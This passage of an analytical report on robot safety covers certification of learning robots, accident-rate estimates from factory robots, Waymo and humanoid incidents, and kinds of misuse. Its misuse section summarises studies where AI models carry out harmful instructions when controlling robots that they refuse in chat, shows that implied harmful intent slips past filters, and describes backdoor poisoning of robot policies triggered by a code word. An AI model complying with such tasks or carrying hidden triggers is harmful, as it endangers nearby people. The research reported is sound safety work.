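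With the gates, harm rates fell for all six models, and four caused no harm on the physical robot. This is promising, but 13 tasks are very few. A model with a one-in-five chance of causing harm in each task would still avoid harm in all 13 about 5 percent of the time. The gates suit a planner that treats "pick up the cup" as one action. But a robot policy can send 50 commands a second, and a movement may become dangerous between two checks.

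Caution can also make a robot less useful. Some models handled a task smoothly in simulation but became so cautious around real people that they had trouble finishing it. If a safeguard stops too much useful work, operators may be tempted to turn it off.

### Releasing updates in stages

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few robots first. This works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose an update causes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours. Ten robots running nonstop for a week would log 1,680 hours, so the fault would have only about a 15 percent chance of showing up. If the company then sent the update to 10,000 robots, the fault would occur about 168 times in the first week.

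Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose limiting a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. Their scale runs from remote control at level 0 to fully open autonomy at level 5. A robot with frozen software, or with updates that need approval, could reach level 4. One that learns on site could reach level 3. One that learns from a fleet could reach only level 2, where people supervise its tasks, unless each site approves the updates.

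A robot would also have to qualify for its level at each site. To work fairly independently around people in a place like a care home, it would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than one intervention per 400 hours. If every update restarted the count, a robot with weekly updates could never qualify, because a week has only 168 hours. Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, a start-up that wants to set such standards, and they acknowledge that they have not validated these thresholds. Still, their proposal directly addresses the possibility that a robot may behave quite differently 90 days after its test, which most certification does not address.

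### What certification covers

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025. It covers physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops. Eide and Holt object that it doesn't cover whether a robot can recognise when it should refuse to act. Ding and colleagues add that it assumes a machine becomes safe when it stops or loses power, which isn't true of a humanoid.

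A separate standard for balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. Agility proposed a standard of this kind, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and is helping to write it. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but also more experience of real deployments than most. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the use of AI in safety systems, where it wants developers to measure how often their AI fails and to keep monitoring it after installation in case its performance drifts.

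ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation is law. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of such systems as central to the new regime. Because the requirement concerns the part that keeps people safe, a policy that only folds shirts would not need this assessment if a separate, fixed controller protected people. It's less clear how the rule treats a person detector like Digit 5's if the developer trains it once and then freezes it.

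The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This could restrict robots that learn new tasks while working, because the manufacturer must define those limits in advance.

The EU's AI Act would originally have applied to some of the same machines, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in July. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission is to lay down the health and safety rules. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organisation, says manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The change removes duplicate paperwork, but the exact duties for learning robots will depend on the Commission's rules.

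### Whether a weekly update could pass

No manufacturer could certify a new policy every week by testing alone. Automation World reports that Digit's safety computer meets "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a learned policy was equally reliable, a company would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. For a weekly update, that means testing on about 18,000 robots around the clock:

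3,000,000 ÷ 168 ≈ 18,000

Digit robots have worked for only about a fiftieth of those 3 million hours in their whole history.

A robot fleet updated weekly could probably still be certified if the updates never changed the parts that keep people safe. The manufacturer would certify fixed limits on force, speed and working area, together with a separate controller, and would assume that the learned policy might command anything. This is already realistic for robot arms behind a fence or light curtain, and probably for slow robots on wheels. Most of the fleet-learning methods described earlier could run under such limits, because they change only the policy.

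Humanoids that keep learning cannot currently be kept safe around people. To stop safely, they depend on balance software that nobody has been able to certify, and the standard for it isn't finished. If developers froze that software and let only the arms keep learning, certification might become possible within a few years. But swinging a heavy box with an arm also affects the robot's balance, so safety tests would have to cover the worst movement that any future update could produce.

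Fixed limits also don't distinguish a hot pan from a cold one, so manufacturers would still have to test each update for mistakes of judgement. The only tests they have for those mistakes are benchmarks like ASIMOV and RoboRisk, which don't come close to showing a failure rate as low as one per million hours.

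## What accident rates to expect

Hardly any humanoids work in homes yet, so nobody can measure how often they will hurt people there. Their safety record so far is little more than a handful of news reports. The best we can do is start with the safety records of factory robots and robotaxis and ask how much of them applies to humanoids.

### Factory robots

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports that American employers sent to the federal workplace-safety agency from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved fixed robots and led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

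*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, 34 involving fixed robots and seven involving mobile ones. At least 24 of the workers died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Deaths rose only slightly, from 19 in the first half of the period to 22 in the second, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot probably fell.

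To turn accidents into a rate, we need a number of robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 393,700 in American factories in IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). If that number had been growing by about 5 percent a year, the average for 2015–2022 was around 300,000. For fixed robots, this gives

54 ÷ (8 × 300,000) ≈ 22 severe accidents per million robot-years

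or one for every 44,000 years that a robot spends in a factory.

The true rate is almost certainly higher. The federal reports leave out states that run their own safety agencies, such as Michigan, which has a large share of the car industry. Layne's count probably misses cases too, because it relied on finding words like "robot" in short descriptions of each death. Together, the two counts imply only about five severe accidents for every death, which seems far too few.

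Ohio's insurance records point the same way. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. Most were for minor injuries, but 159 workers had to miss at least eight days. That is about eight a year in a single state, compared with fewer than ten severe accidents a year in the federal reports. If a tenth of America's robots were in Ohio, which is only a guess, the state had about 20,000 on average over those years, and the rate was

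159 ÷ (20 × 20,000) ≈ 400 lost-time injuries per million robot-years

Some of these injuries were much milder than an amputation, and some were back strains from lifting parts. But even this count is incomplete, because many very large employers insure themselves and some workers never file a claim.

Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. They also cite studies from developing countries in which injury rates rose during the first years of robot use and fell later, as safety regulation took hold. If humanoids follow the same pattern, their first years in a new kind of workplace will be the most dangerous.

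These figures apply best to robots that stay behind barriers. A fixed robot can run for thousands of hours with nobody in reach, so its low accident rate is a poor guide to the risk of an hour spent next to a person. The deaths during maintenance are a more useful warning. When a household robot jams or falls over, the person who reaches in to free it will usually be its owner, who has no training and may not know how to cut the power.

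Mobile robots would be a closer comparison, but we have no good count of how many work in the United States. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put worldwide shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. We can't divide the 23 American accidents by either figure, because both count one year's worldwide sales rather than the robots in use in the United States.

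### Waymo's record

Robotaxis already work among the public without barriers, and one company has published enough data to calculate a rate. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
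| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes over that distance, while human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could have played a part in such a small count, but the 95 percent confidence range only goes up to about 8.8 crashes, which would still be 85 percent fewer than 58.

The human benchmark combines police crash records with estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For the middle row of the table, Waymo raises the human figure to account for the about 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury figure this way. Waymo's crashes are included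 regardless of who was at fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's record in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes at the time, so the researchers removed every crash that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police. After that adjustment, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. By city, it had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

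One objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, but a study of insurance claims partly answers the point about old cars. The study, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covered 25 million miles and found 90 percent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from recent model years.

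The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Waymo has not driven far enough to give a separate result for deaths. It classes a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report, so the count of serious injuries may still rise. None of these weaknesses seems big enough to overturn a reduction of 95 percent.

Other operators are much harder to judge. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to report for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but neither company had published its driverless mileage, so we can't calculate their crash rates. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's record is that of one careful company, so we shouldn't assume that its competitors are equally safe.

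### Why a home is different from a road

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took 11 years to open its driverless service to the public, in Phoenix in 2020. Its engineers could concentrate on a single task, in mapped cities where lanes, signals and traffic laws make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. Homes have no such rules, and a toddler may grab a robot's leg while the robot is carrying a kettle.

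A car can also usually brake when the situation is unclear, whereas a humanoid may fall if it loses power. And a household robot would do hundreds of tasks, each with its own risks of injury.

Most collisions with a household humanoid should do much less damage than a car crash, because the robot carries much less energy. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 193,000 joules of kinetic energy, around 470 times as much as the falling 60-kilogram robot in the previous section. However, a robot carrying a knife or boiling water can cause serious harm with very little energy.

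Waymo's figures also combine many software versions, so they show that the fleet was safe on average while its software changed. This is encouraging for fleets that keep learning. But the company tests each version before release, and the average could hide a less safe version.

### Humanoid injuries so far

The best-known accident happened in June 2026 at an amusement park in China's Xinjiang region. A Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), performed a spinning kick and hit a boy who was watching. He doubled over in pain but wasn't seriously injured (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

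A worse case became public that August. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Hubei in November 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls. The company that ran the show has since settled with the family, according to 三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實：宇樹機器人* (2026).

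In February 2026, a humanoid at a shopping centre in Chengdu left its planned path and knocked over an older spectator, bruising them. In March, a dancing G1 robot hit a child with its arm at a festival in Shanxi (Lim, 2026, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*).

All four accidents happened at shows, where robots typically perform programmed moves or follow a remote control, so the accidents are weak evidence about robots that learn. They do show that spectators had little protection, as there was no physical barrier in Hubei, Chengdu or Xinjiang. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who can afford a robot can put on shows, and that operators don't know what counts as safe enough because the industry has no common standard. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag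 behind the technology.

We found no public count of humanoid injuries per robot-hour, though one may exist, so we can only estimate the rate very roughly. By Counterpoint's numbers, companies had installed about 16,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 and shipped another 22,000 by the middle of 2026, so perhaps 27,000 were in use on average between the accidents in Hubei and Xinjiang. If each ran for an hour a day over those eight months, the total would be about 6.5 million hours. Four injuries would then be about 0.6 per million hours, or about 0.15 if we count only the girl's injury, the one that was clearly serious. This could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because nobody knows how long these robots ran or how many accidents never reached the news.

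### From failed tasks to injuries

We can also start from how often robots fail. A robot that does 60 tasks an hour with 99 percent success fails 0.6 times an hour, or once every 100 minutes. Over a working year of 2,400 hours, that makes 1,440 failures. Nearly all of these failures will be harmless, such as a dropped sock or a crooked label. The rate of serious injuries is

injuries per hour = tasks per hour × failure rate × p × s

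where p is the share of failures that reach a person and s is the share of those that injure the person seriously.

Suppose one failure in a thousand reaches someone, and one in a thousand of those causes a serious injury. The rate is then

60 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.6 per million hours

The rate would be 0.006 if both shares were ten times smaller, and 60 if both were ten times larger. Nobody has measured either share for a general-purpose robot, so we can infer very little about injuries from success rates alone. The shares also depend heavily on the job. A robot that packs phones in an empty room has almost no one to hurt, while every failure by a robot that lifts patients affects a patient.

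Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would cut injuries tenfold only if dangerous failures fell by the same proportion as harmless ones. That is doubtful if robots learn mostly from common failures. Counting only failures also leaves out injuries from tasks that succeed, such as when a robot hands someone a hot pan as asked and the person is burned.

### How many safe hours prove anything

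Suppose a fleet runs for N hours without a serious injury. If the true rate is r per hour, and injuries happen independently of one another, the chance of such a clean record is

P = e^(−rN)

This falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. So after N hours without a serious injury, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below

r = 3 ÷ N

People who test rare risks call this the rule of three. The previous section's figure of 3 million hours for a weekly update came from the same rule.

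For human drivers, the benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A new robotaxi company would need

3 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

without a single one to show that its cars were at least as safe. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, some of them perhaps supervised. Average human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 12 percent of the time, so even a perfect record would not settle the matter.

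To apply the rule to humanoids, we need a rate per hour. At an average of 20 miles an hour, human drivers have about 4.2 serious-injury crashes per million hours, so a humanoid fleet would need about 700,000 hours without a serious injury to match them. This is a low bar, since driving is one of the most dangerous things that most people do. We don't have a good figure for how often a human cleaner or carer seriously injures someone. The table shows what different answers would require, if each robot works 2,400 hours a year:

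| Human benchmark | Injury-free hours needed | Robots needed to log them in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 per million hours (driving) | 700,000 | 300 |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 1,250 |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 12,500 |
| 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million | 125,000 |

Even if Digit's 65,000 hours of work involved no serious injury, the rule would only put the rate of such injuries below 46 per million hours, a limit about 11 times the rate for human drivers.

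One serious injury raises the requirement by more than half, from 3 divided by the benchmark to about 4.7 divided by the benchmark. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but the rate may change if the robot's software, work or surroundings change.

### Serious injuries in a year

No one can forecast these numbers well, so the figures below are our own estimates. We took one rate from each kind of record and applied it to fleets of two sizes, assuming each robot works 2,400 hours a year.

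The low rate, 0.01 serious injuries per million hours, is based on fixed factory robots. If they run 4,000 hours a year, their rate is about 0.006 based on the federal reports and about 0.1 based on the Ohio claims. We chose a rate near the bottom of that range because many of the Ohio injuries were mild. The middle rate, 0.2, is close to the estimate for humanoids at shows and to Waymo's rate, calculated from three serious-injury crashes and assuming its cars average 20 miles an hour. The high rate, 4, is roughly that of human drivers.

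| Serious injuries per million hours | 100,000 robots | 1 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.01) | 2 a year | 24 a year |
| Middle (0.2) | 48 a year | 480 a year |
| High (4) | 960 a year | 9,600 a year |

The definition of a serious injury differs slightly between these records, but that matters much less than the 400-fold gap between the low and high rates. A fleet of 100,000 humanoids could exist within a year or two, though most of today's humanoids do physical work for far fewer than 2,400 hours a year.

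We expect robots that stay behind barriers to have accidents at close to the low rate. For robots that work among people, our best guess is the middle rate, but a robot that fails 0.6 times an hour would achieve that only if no more than one failure in 3 million caused a serious injury. At the high rate, one failure in 150,000 would cause a serious injury. The first general-purpose robots in homes could plausibly have accidents at the high rate, because they will encounter children, pets and stairs before their makers have much experience with any of these.

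The main reason to hope for fewer serious injuries is that slow, light robots move with little energy, so most of their mistakes in a kitchen will do no worse than break a plate or bruise a shin. However, companies may give robots more dangerous work as they become more skilled, which is the main reason to fear more injuries. A robot that folds laundry and later starts helping people out of the bath could fail less often but injure more people.

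### Safer robots and more injuries

The yearly total is the number of robots, times the hours each one works, times the injury rate. It falls only if the rate drops faster than the hours grow. Suppose a fleet starts with 100,000 robots at the middle rate and doubles every year, while the rate falls by 30 percent a year:

| Year | Robots | Serious injuries per million hours | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
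| 1 | 100,000 | 0.20 | 48 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 0.14 | 67 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 0.10 | 94 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 0.07 | 132 |

By the fourth year, the injury rate per hour near one of these robots is about a third of what it was in the first, but nearly three times as many people get hurt. The rate would have to halve every year to keep the number of injuries from rising. In Ohio's factories, claims fell by half even as American industry added robots, but that took two decades, and the number of robots there grew much more slowly.

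News reports will mostly follow the total number of accidents rather than the rate. One forecast cited by 中国新闻周刊 is that China's robot rental market will grow tenfold in 2026, to 10 billion yuan. With that much growth, the number of accidents at robot shows could rise several times over even as each show became safer.

The total also leaves out injuries that robots prevent. Waymo's cars were in about three serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would probably have been in 55 more. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study that linked robots to a 5 percent fall in disability, presumably because robots took over some of the heaviest work. A million humanoids that seriously injured 480 people a year could still do more good than harm if they took over enough dangerous lifting and climbing. A robot that folds shirts in a living room prevents very few injuries, so it has to be safe enough that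 its convenience alone justifies the risk.

Unless companies publish their fleets' operating hours as well as their accidents, outsiders can't tell whether a fleet had fewer accidents because it was safer or because it was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate an accident rate for Waymo because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS concluded that the American reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

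## What misuse to expect

The injury estimates above cover accidents, in which nobody wanted the robot to hurt anyone. People can also do harm with robots on purpose, and such misuse comes in four kinds:

1. An owner directs a robot to do harm.
2. An outsider takes over someone else's robot.
3. Someone secretly records people through a robot's cameras and microphones.
4. Someone corrupts training data, and the fault reaches a shared policy.

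We leave out military use, because states can lawfully use robots in war and counting it as misuse would not help us understand crime. An outsider who hijacked a military robot would still belong in the second group. In 2022, six companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, but the American start-up Foundation is developing its Phantom humanoid for both military and industrial work.

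### Owners who direct a robot to do harm

In October 2026, police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall after it touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that the suspects, the robot's presumed owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion, allegedly streamed the incident online. A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us". Police had not charged either suspect and were still examining whether someone had controlled the robot live or programmed its movements in advance.

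We found no confirmed case of an owner using a general-purpose robot to injure someone seriously. Researchers have tested whether robots would refuse to help, and most of the results are bad.

A vision-language-action model can't refuse in words, because it outputs only movements. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave Physical Intelligence's π0.5 simulated kitchen tasks, each with a stated reason, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The model completed 95 to 97 percent of the tasks with harmful reasons and 97 percent of those with harmless ones. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen robot policies, and ten model families produced movement in response to every harmful instruction. That test counted almost any movement as unsafe, so it doesn't show that the robots could have carried out the instructions.

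General-purpose AI models refuse dangerous instructions much less often when they control a robot than in chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five dangerous instructions, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a battery pack in water, and then ran six of the models on a real two-armed robot.

| What the model did | Requests refused |
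|---|---|
| Answered a user in text | 73% |
| Wrote a plan in text for a robot | 84% |
| Wrote a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved a simulated robot's grippers | 19% |
| Moved a real robot's grippers | 18% |
| Moved a real robot's joints (three models) | 41% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but refused none on the real robot. The models sometimes failed to recognise an object, or named it but didn't work out what would happen. They refused the doll task most often, and *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that four of six models mostly refused to harm the doll. But each task had only one wording, and only the doll task was openly violent.

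In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 attempts at harmful tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and completed four of them. As a simple remedy, Grover showed the model the same camera pictures and first asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and approved all 15 harmless ones. Because this check happens only once, before the robot moves, it may miss a danger that appears later.

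An instruction that sounds harmless can also be dangerous to carry out. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on such instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent when the models controlled a simulated arm. In 73 percent of the unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. The whole increase came from three openly released models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2 to 80 percent, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10 percent.

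This seems to contradict Grover's result, since GPT-6 Astra was one of those two. One likely reason for the difference is that Alt's robots could speak to the operator and stop at any time, whereas the only exit in Grover's setup was meant for impossible tasks. If so, developers could fix part of the problem by giving the model a proper way to refuse.

Requests made without malicious intent can also cause problems. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), an older Google planning model for robots refrained from following only 16.5 percent of 6,069 instructions that it should not have followed. The best model tested refrained from following 39 percent.

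### Outsiders who take over a robot

Attackers appear to have already taken over some robot vacuum cleaners. *Robot Vacuums That Collect Photos, Videos And Audio Of Users* (Pam, 2024) repeats a Techdirt report of machines that began shouting obscenities and chasing dogs. We found no confirmed criminal takeover of a humanoid.

Researchers have shown that far larger takeovers are possible. In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller and found he had access to nearly 7,000 DJI vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He reported the flaw, and DJI fixed it. In October, he found he could reach what appeared to be Energize Lab's entire active fleet of 68,000 small companion robots, along with 13 million conversations, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots*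 (2026).

Humanoids have similar weaknesses. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), from The Hacker News, reports two ways to gain full control of a version of the G1, one of which works from nearby. The Hacker News could not confirm which software versions fix the flaws. Security also varies widely between makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark for four-legged robots and reports that Unitree's have had serious flaws that affect whole fleets. It also reports that a Spanish cybersecurity centre disclosed several significant flaws in October 2025 in a robot that military forces use to guard perimeters.

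Few people who could exploit a security flaw in a robot have a reason to. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) rates the practical risk to most British households as small. That seems right as long as the typical home robot is a vacuum, which can't pick up a knife. An attack that makes thousands of household robots hurt people at the same moment is still conjecture. It would need a serious security flaw, robots skilled enough to hurt people, and someone who wanted to cause mass injury.

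### Secret recording

Recording requires no physical skill from the robot, which may be why it has already led to a prison sentence. A man in Taiwan saw his wife with another man through his robot vacuum's app and saved the footage. Tom's Hardware's *Man uses robot vacuum to covertly record his wife's affair* reports that he won about $19,000 in compensation for the affair, but then received five months in prison for the recording. Fradella, Grispos and Joun explain in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* that American laws against secret recording can also apply to home robots, although courts may still use the recordings as evidence.

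Makers collect data too, sometimes without the owner's knowledge. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot-security company, which could benefit from such findings. But the team also called the G1's security design the most mature it had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that others may be less secure.

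Fleet learning would make this problem bigger, because a company has to collect recordings of its robots' work to train on it. The vacuum maker Ecovacs has confirmed that it trains its AI on data from customers who opted in, according to Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024). Employees, hackers or jealous spouses might want to see what the robots filmed in people's homes. A company that trained its robots mainly in simulation would have much less reason to collect video from them.

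### Corrupted training data

We found no confirmed case of anyone corrupting the training data of a robot policy in commercial use. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports laboratory experiments that planted hidden behaviour in robot policies by corrupting only 1 percent of their training data. Such a policy works normally until it encounters a signal the attacker has chosen, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the signal was a code word.

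These experiments show what a corrupted policy could do, but not how easily an outsider could corrupt one. *State Backdoor* (2026) points out that earlier attacks used synthetic data and assumed access to the training process, which most criminals don't have.

The opportunity to corrupt a robot's training data depends partly on where the data comes from. One robot in the 96-robot fleet supplied about 1 percent of that fleet's new data. People judged every attempt, which would probably have caught crude sabotage, but a company with 100,000 robots couldn't afford to do that. One percent of GEN-1's recordings is 5,000 hours, far more than one person could record unnoticed. Anyone can upload video to the internet, though nobody has shown that corrupted video alone can plant a particular movement in a robot.

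### Why there is no base rate

To calculate a rate of misuse, we would need to know how many incidents happen and how many robots are in use. Incidents are hard to count because police statistics don't normally record whether a robot was used in a crime, and people whom a robot secretly records may never find out. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it also includes flaws that researchers found and reported, such as the one Azdoufal discovered (OECD, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, 2026), so counting its entries would not give the number of crimes. The number of published flaws mostly reflects how hard researchers are looking for them.

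Consumer drones are the best available comparison. DJI released its first Phantom, an early ready-to-fly drone for the mass market, in January 2013. Prisons in England and Wales recorded no drone incidents that year, two in 2014, 33 in 2015 and about 1,700 in the year to March 2025. Better recording probably explains part of the rise. So drone crime began within a year or two of cheap drones going on sale, but took about a decade to become routine.

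Organised crime seems to have moved at a similar pace. eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* says that Europol, the EU's police agency, sees 2022 as the turning point, when criminals began using unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and in water. Europol attributes much of the innovation to recent wars and has found drone pilots who sell their services online, according to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*. But robotics experts who spoke to The Verge doubted that criminals would take up other robots as quickly as Europol imagines.

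American owners have registered roughly 800,000 drones. If England and Wales had half a million, which is only a guess, the prison figures would give

1,700 ÷ 500,000 = 3.4 incidents per 1,000 drones per year

At that rate, 100,000 humanoids would be involved in 340 incidents a year. We expect far fewer, because drones let smugglers fly goods over a wall while staying out of sight, which they couldn't do before. A humanoid mostly does what a person can already do, but more slowly, more conspicuously and at a much higher price. For recording and takeovers, though, the comparison with drones may understate the risk, because household robots are already inside homes and one flaw in a maker's servers can expose thousands of them.

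### How the source of learning changes the risk

If a robot can learn a new task from only about an hour of robot data, harmful tasks also become cheaper to teach. That hour would cost at most about $150 at the Chinese teleoperation prices quoted earlier. The low price depends on the model's huge pretraining, so whoever controls access to the model also controls who can teach it at that price.

A company that runs a central fleet can refuse a request, keep a log and cut off a customer. Refusal is probably the weakest of these powers, because the company has to recognise the request's purpose. In Karne and Balaji's tests, three filters flagged 92 to 98 percent of instructions that stated the harm bluntly, but at most 6 percent of those that only implied it. Human readers recognised the intent in 82 percent of the implied cases. To catch even half of the implied requests, most of the filters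 would have had to flag about 10 percent of harmless ones. A log is useful even when the filter misses a request, and could quickly show whether someone had steered the Cologne robot live.

None of these safeguards works once a company releases a model openly. Anyone with a copy can remove the checks and teach it new tasks on their own robot, and the developer can't take the copy back. Openness also has benefits. Karne and Balaji could study π0.5 because its parameters are public, and independent researchers found most of the security flaws above without the makers' help. A centrally controlled fleet has its own danger, since anyone who breaks into the central system can reach every robot.

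The main reply to these worries is that people can often do harm more easily with ordinary tools than with a robot. A robot costs thousands of dollars, might fumble the attack and may keep a record of its instructions. Grover's robot completed only four of its 15 harmful tasks, mostly because it was clumsy. This reply is convincing for most violence and theft, and will remain so for some years even as robots become more skilled. It is much weaker when a robot lets someone act from a distance, reach an audience or get into a private home, as in Cologne and Taiwan.

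### What we expect by 2030

These forecasts assume that humanoid sales keep growing quickly and that no major new law changes how makers secure their robots.

| Misuse | Forecast to the end of 2030 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner directs harm | Repeated cases of harassment and filmed stunts | High |
| Owner directs harm | Deliberate serious injuries in at most a few cases a year worldwide | Medium |
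| Outsider takes over | More flaws that expose thousands of robots at once | High |
| Outsider takes over | Some pranks and extortion, but no mass physical attack | Medium |
| Secret recording | The most common kind, mainly by partners, relatives and others with access to the robot | High |
| Corrupted training data | Many laboratory demonstrations and at most a few confirmed cases in working fleets | Low |

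Our confidence is lowest for corrupted data because a successful attack might look like an ordinary fault, or never come to light.

Turning these forecasts into rates would require police to record when someone used a robot in a crime and whether that person owned it. Makers would have to publish how many robots are active, how many confirmed takeovers and leaks they had, and how many robots each one affected. Without that last figure, a flaw that exposes 7,000 vacuums could count as one incident or as 7,000. Makers should also report corrupted data they catch before training, since these near misses may be the only data corruption cases anyone can count.

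## Which signs would show that the change has begun

The change to learning mostly from the physical world will probably be gradual. Robots would first need less help, then work longer hours, and only later would their own recordings make up most of the training data. The two early signs we would watch most closely are a steep fall in the human work needed for each hour a robot operates and evidence that practice at one job makes robots better at others. Companies publish little about either, and most of what they publish comes from tests they designed themselves.

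### What outsiders have measured

RoboDojo, which a mostly academic team released in July 2026, is probably the most independent test of real robots. It includes 18 tasks, such as inserting a charger and packing a backpack, on three types of two-armed robot (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RoboDojo*). Staff reset each scene to match a stored image, and three people score every attempt without knowing which policy they are watching. A non-profit foundation maintains the ranking and takes no company money for it.

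The best of ten policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 percent of attempts. Expert teleoperators succeeded every time with the same robots, so the hardware wasn't the obstacle. Each policy had 100 demonstrations per task, or about an hour of robot data. Generalist reports a 99 percent success rate for GEN-1 with about as much data, but the company chose the tasks itself, and GEN-1 wasn't among the ten policies. A developer has to release its model to get a verified place in the ranking, which probably keeps out some of the strongest models.

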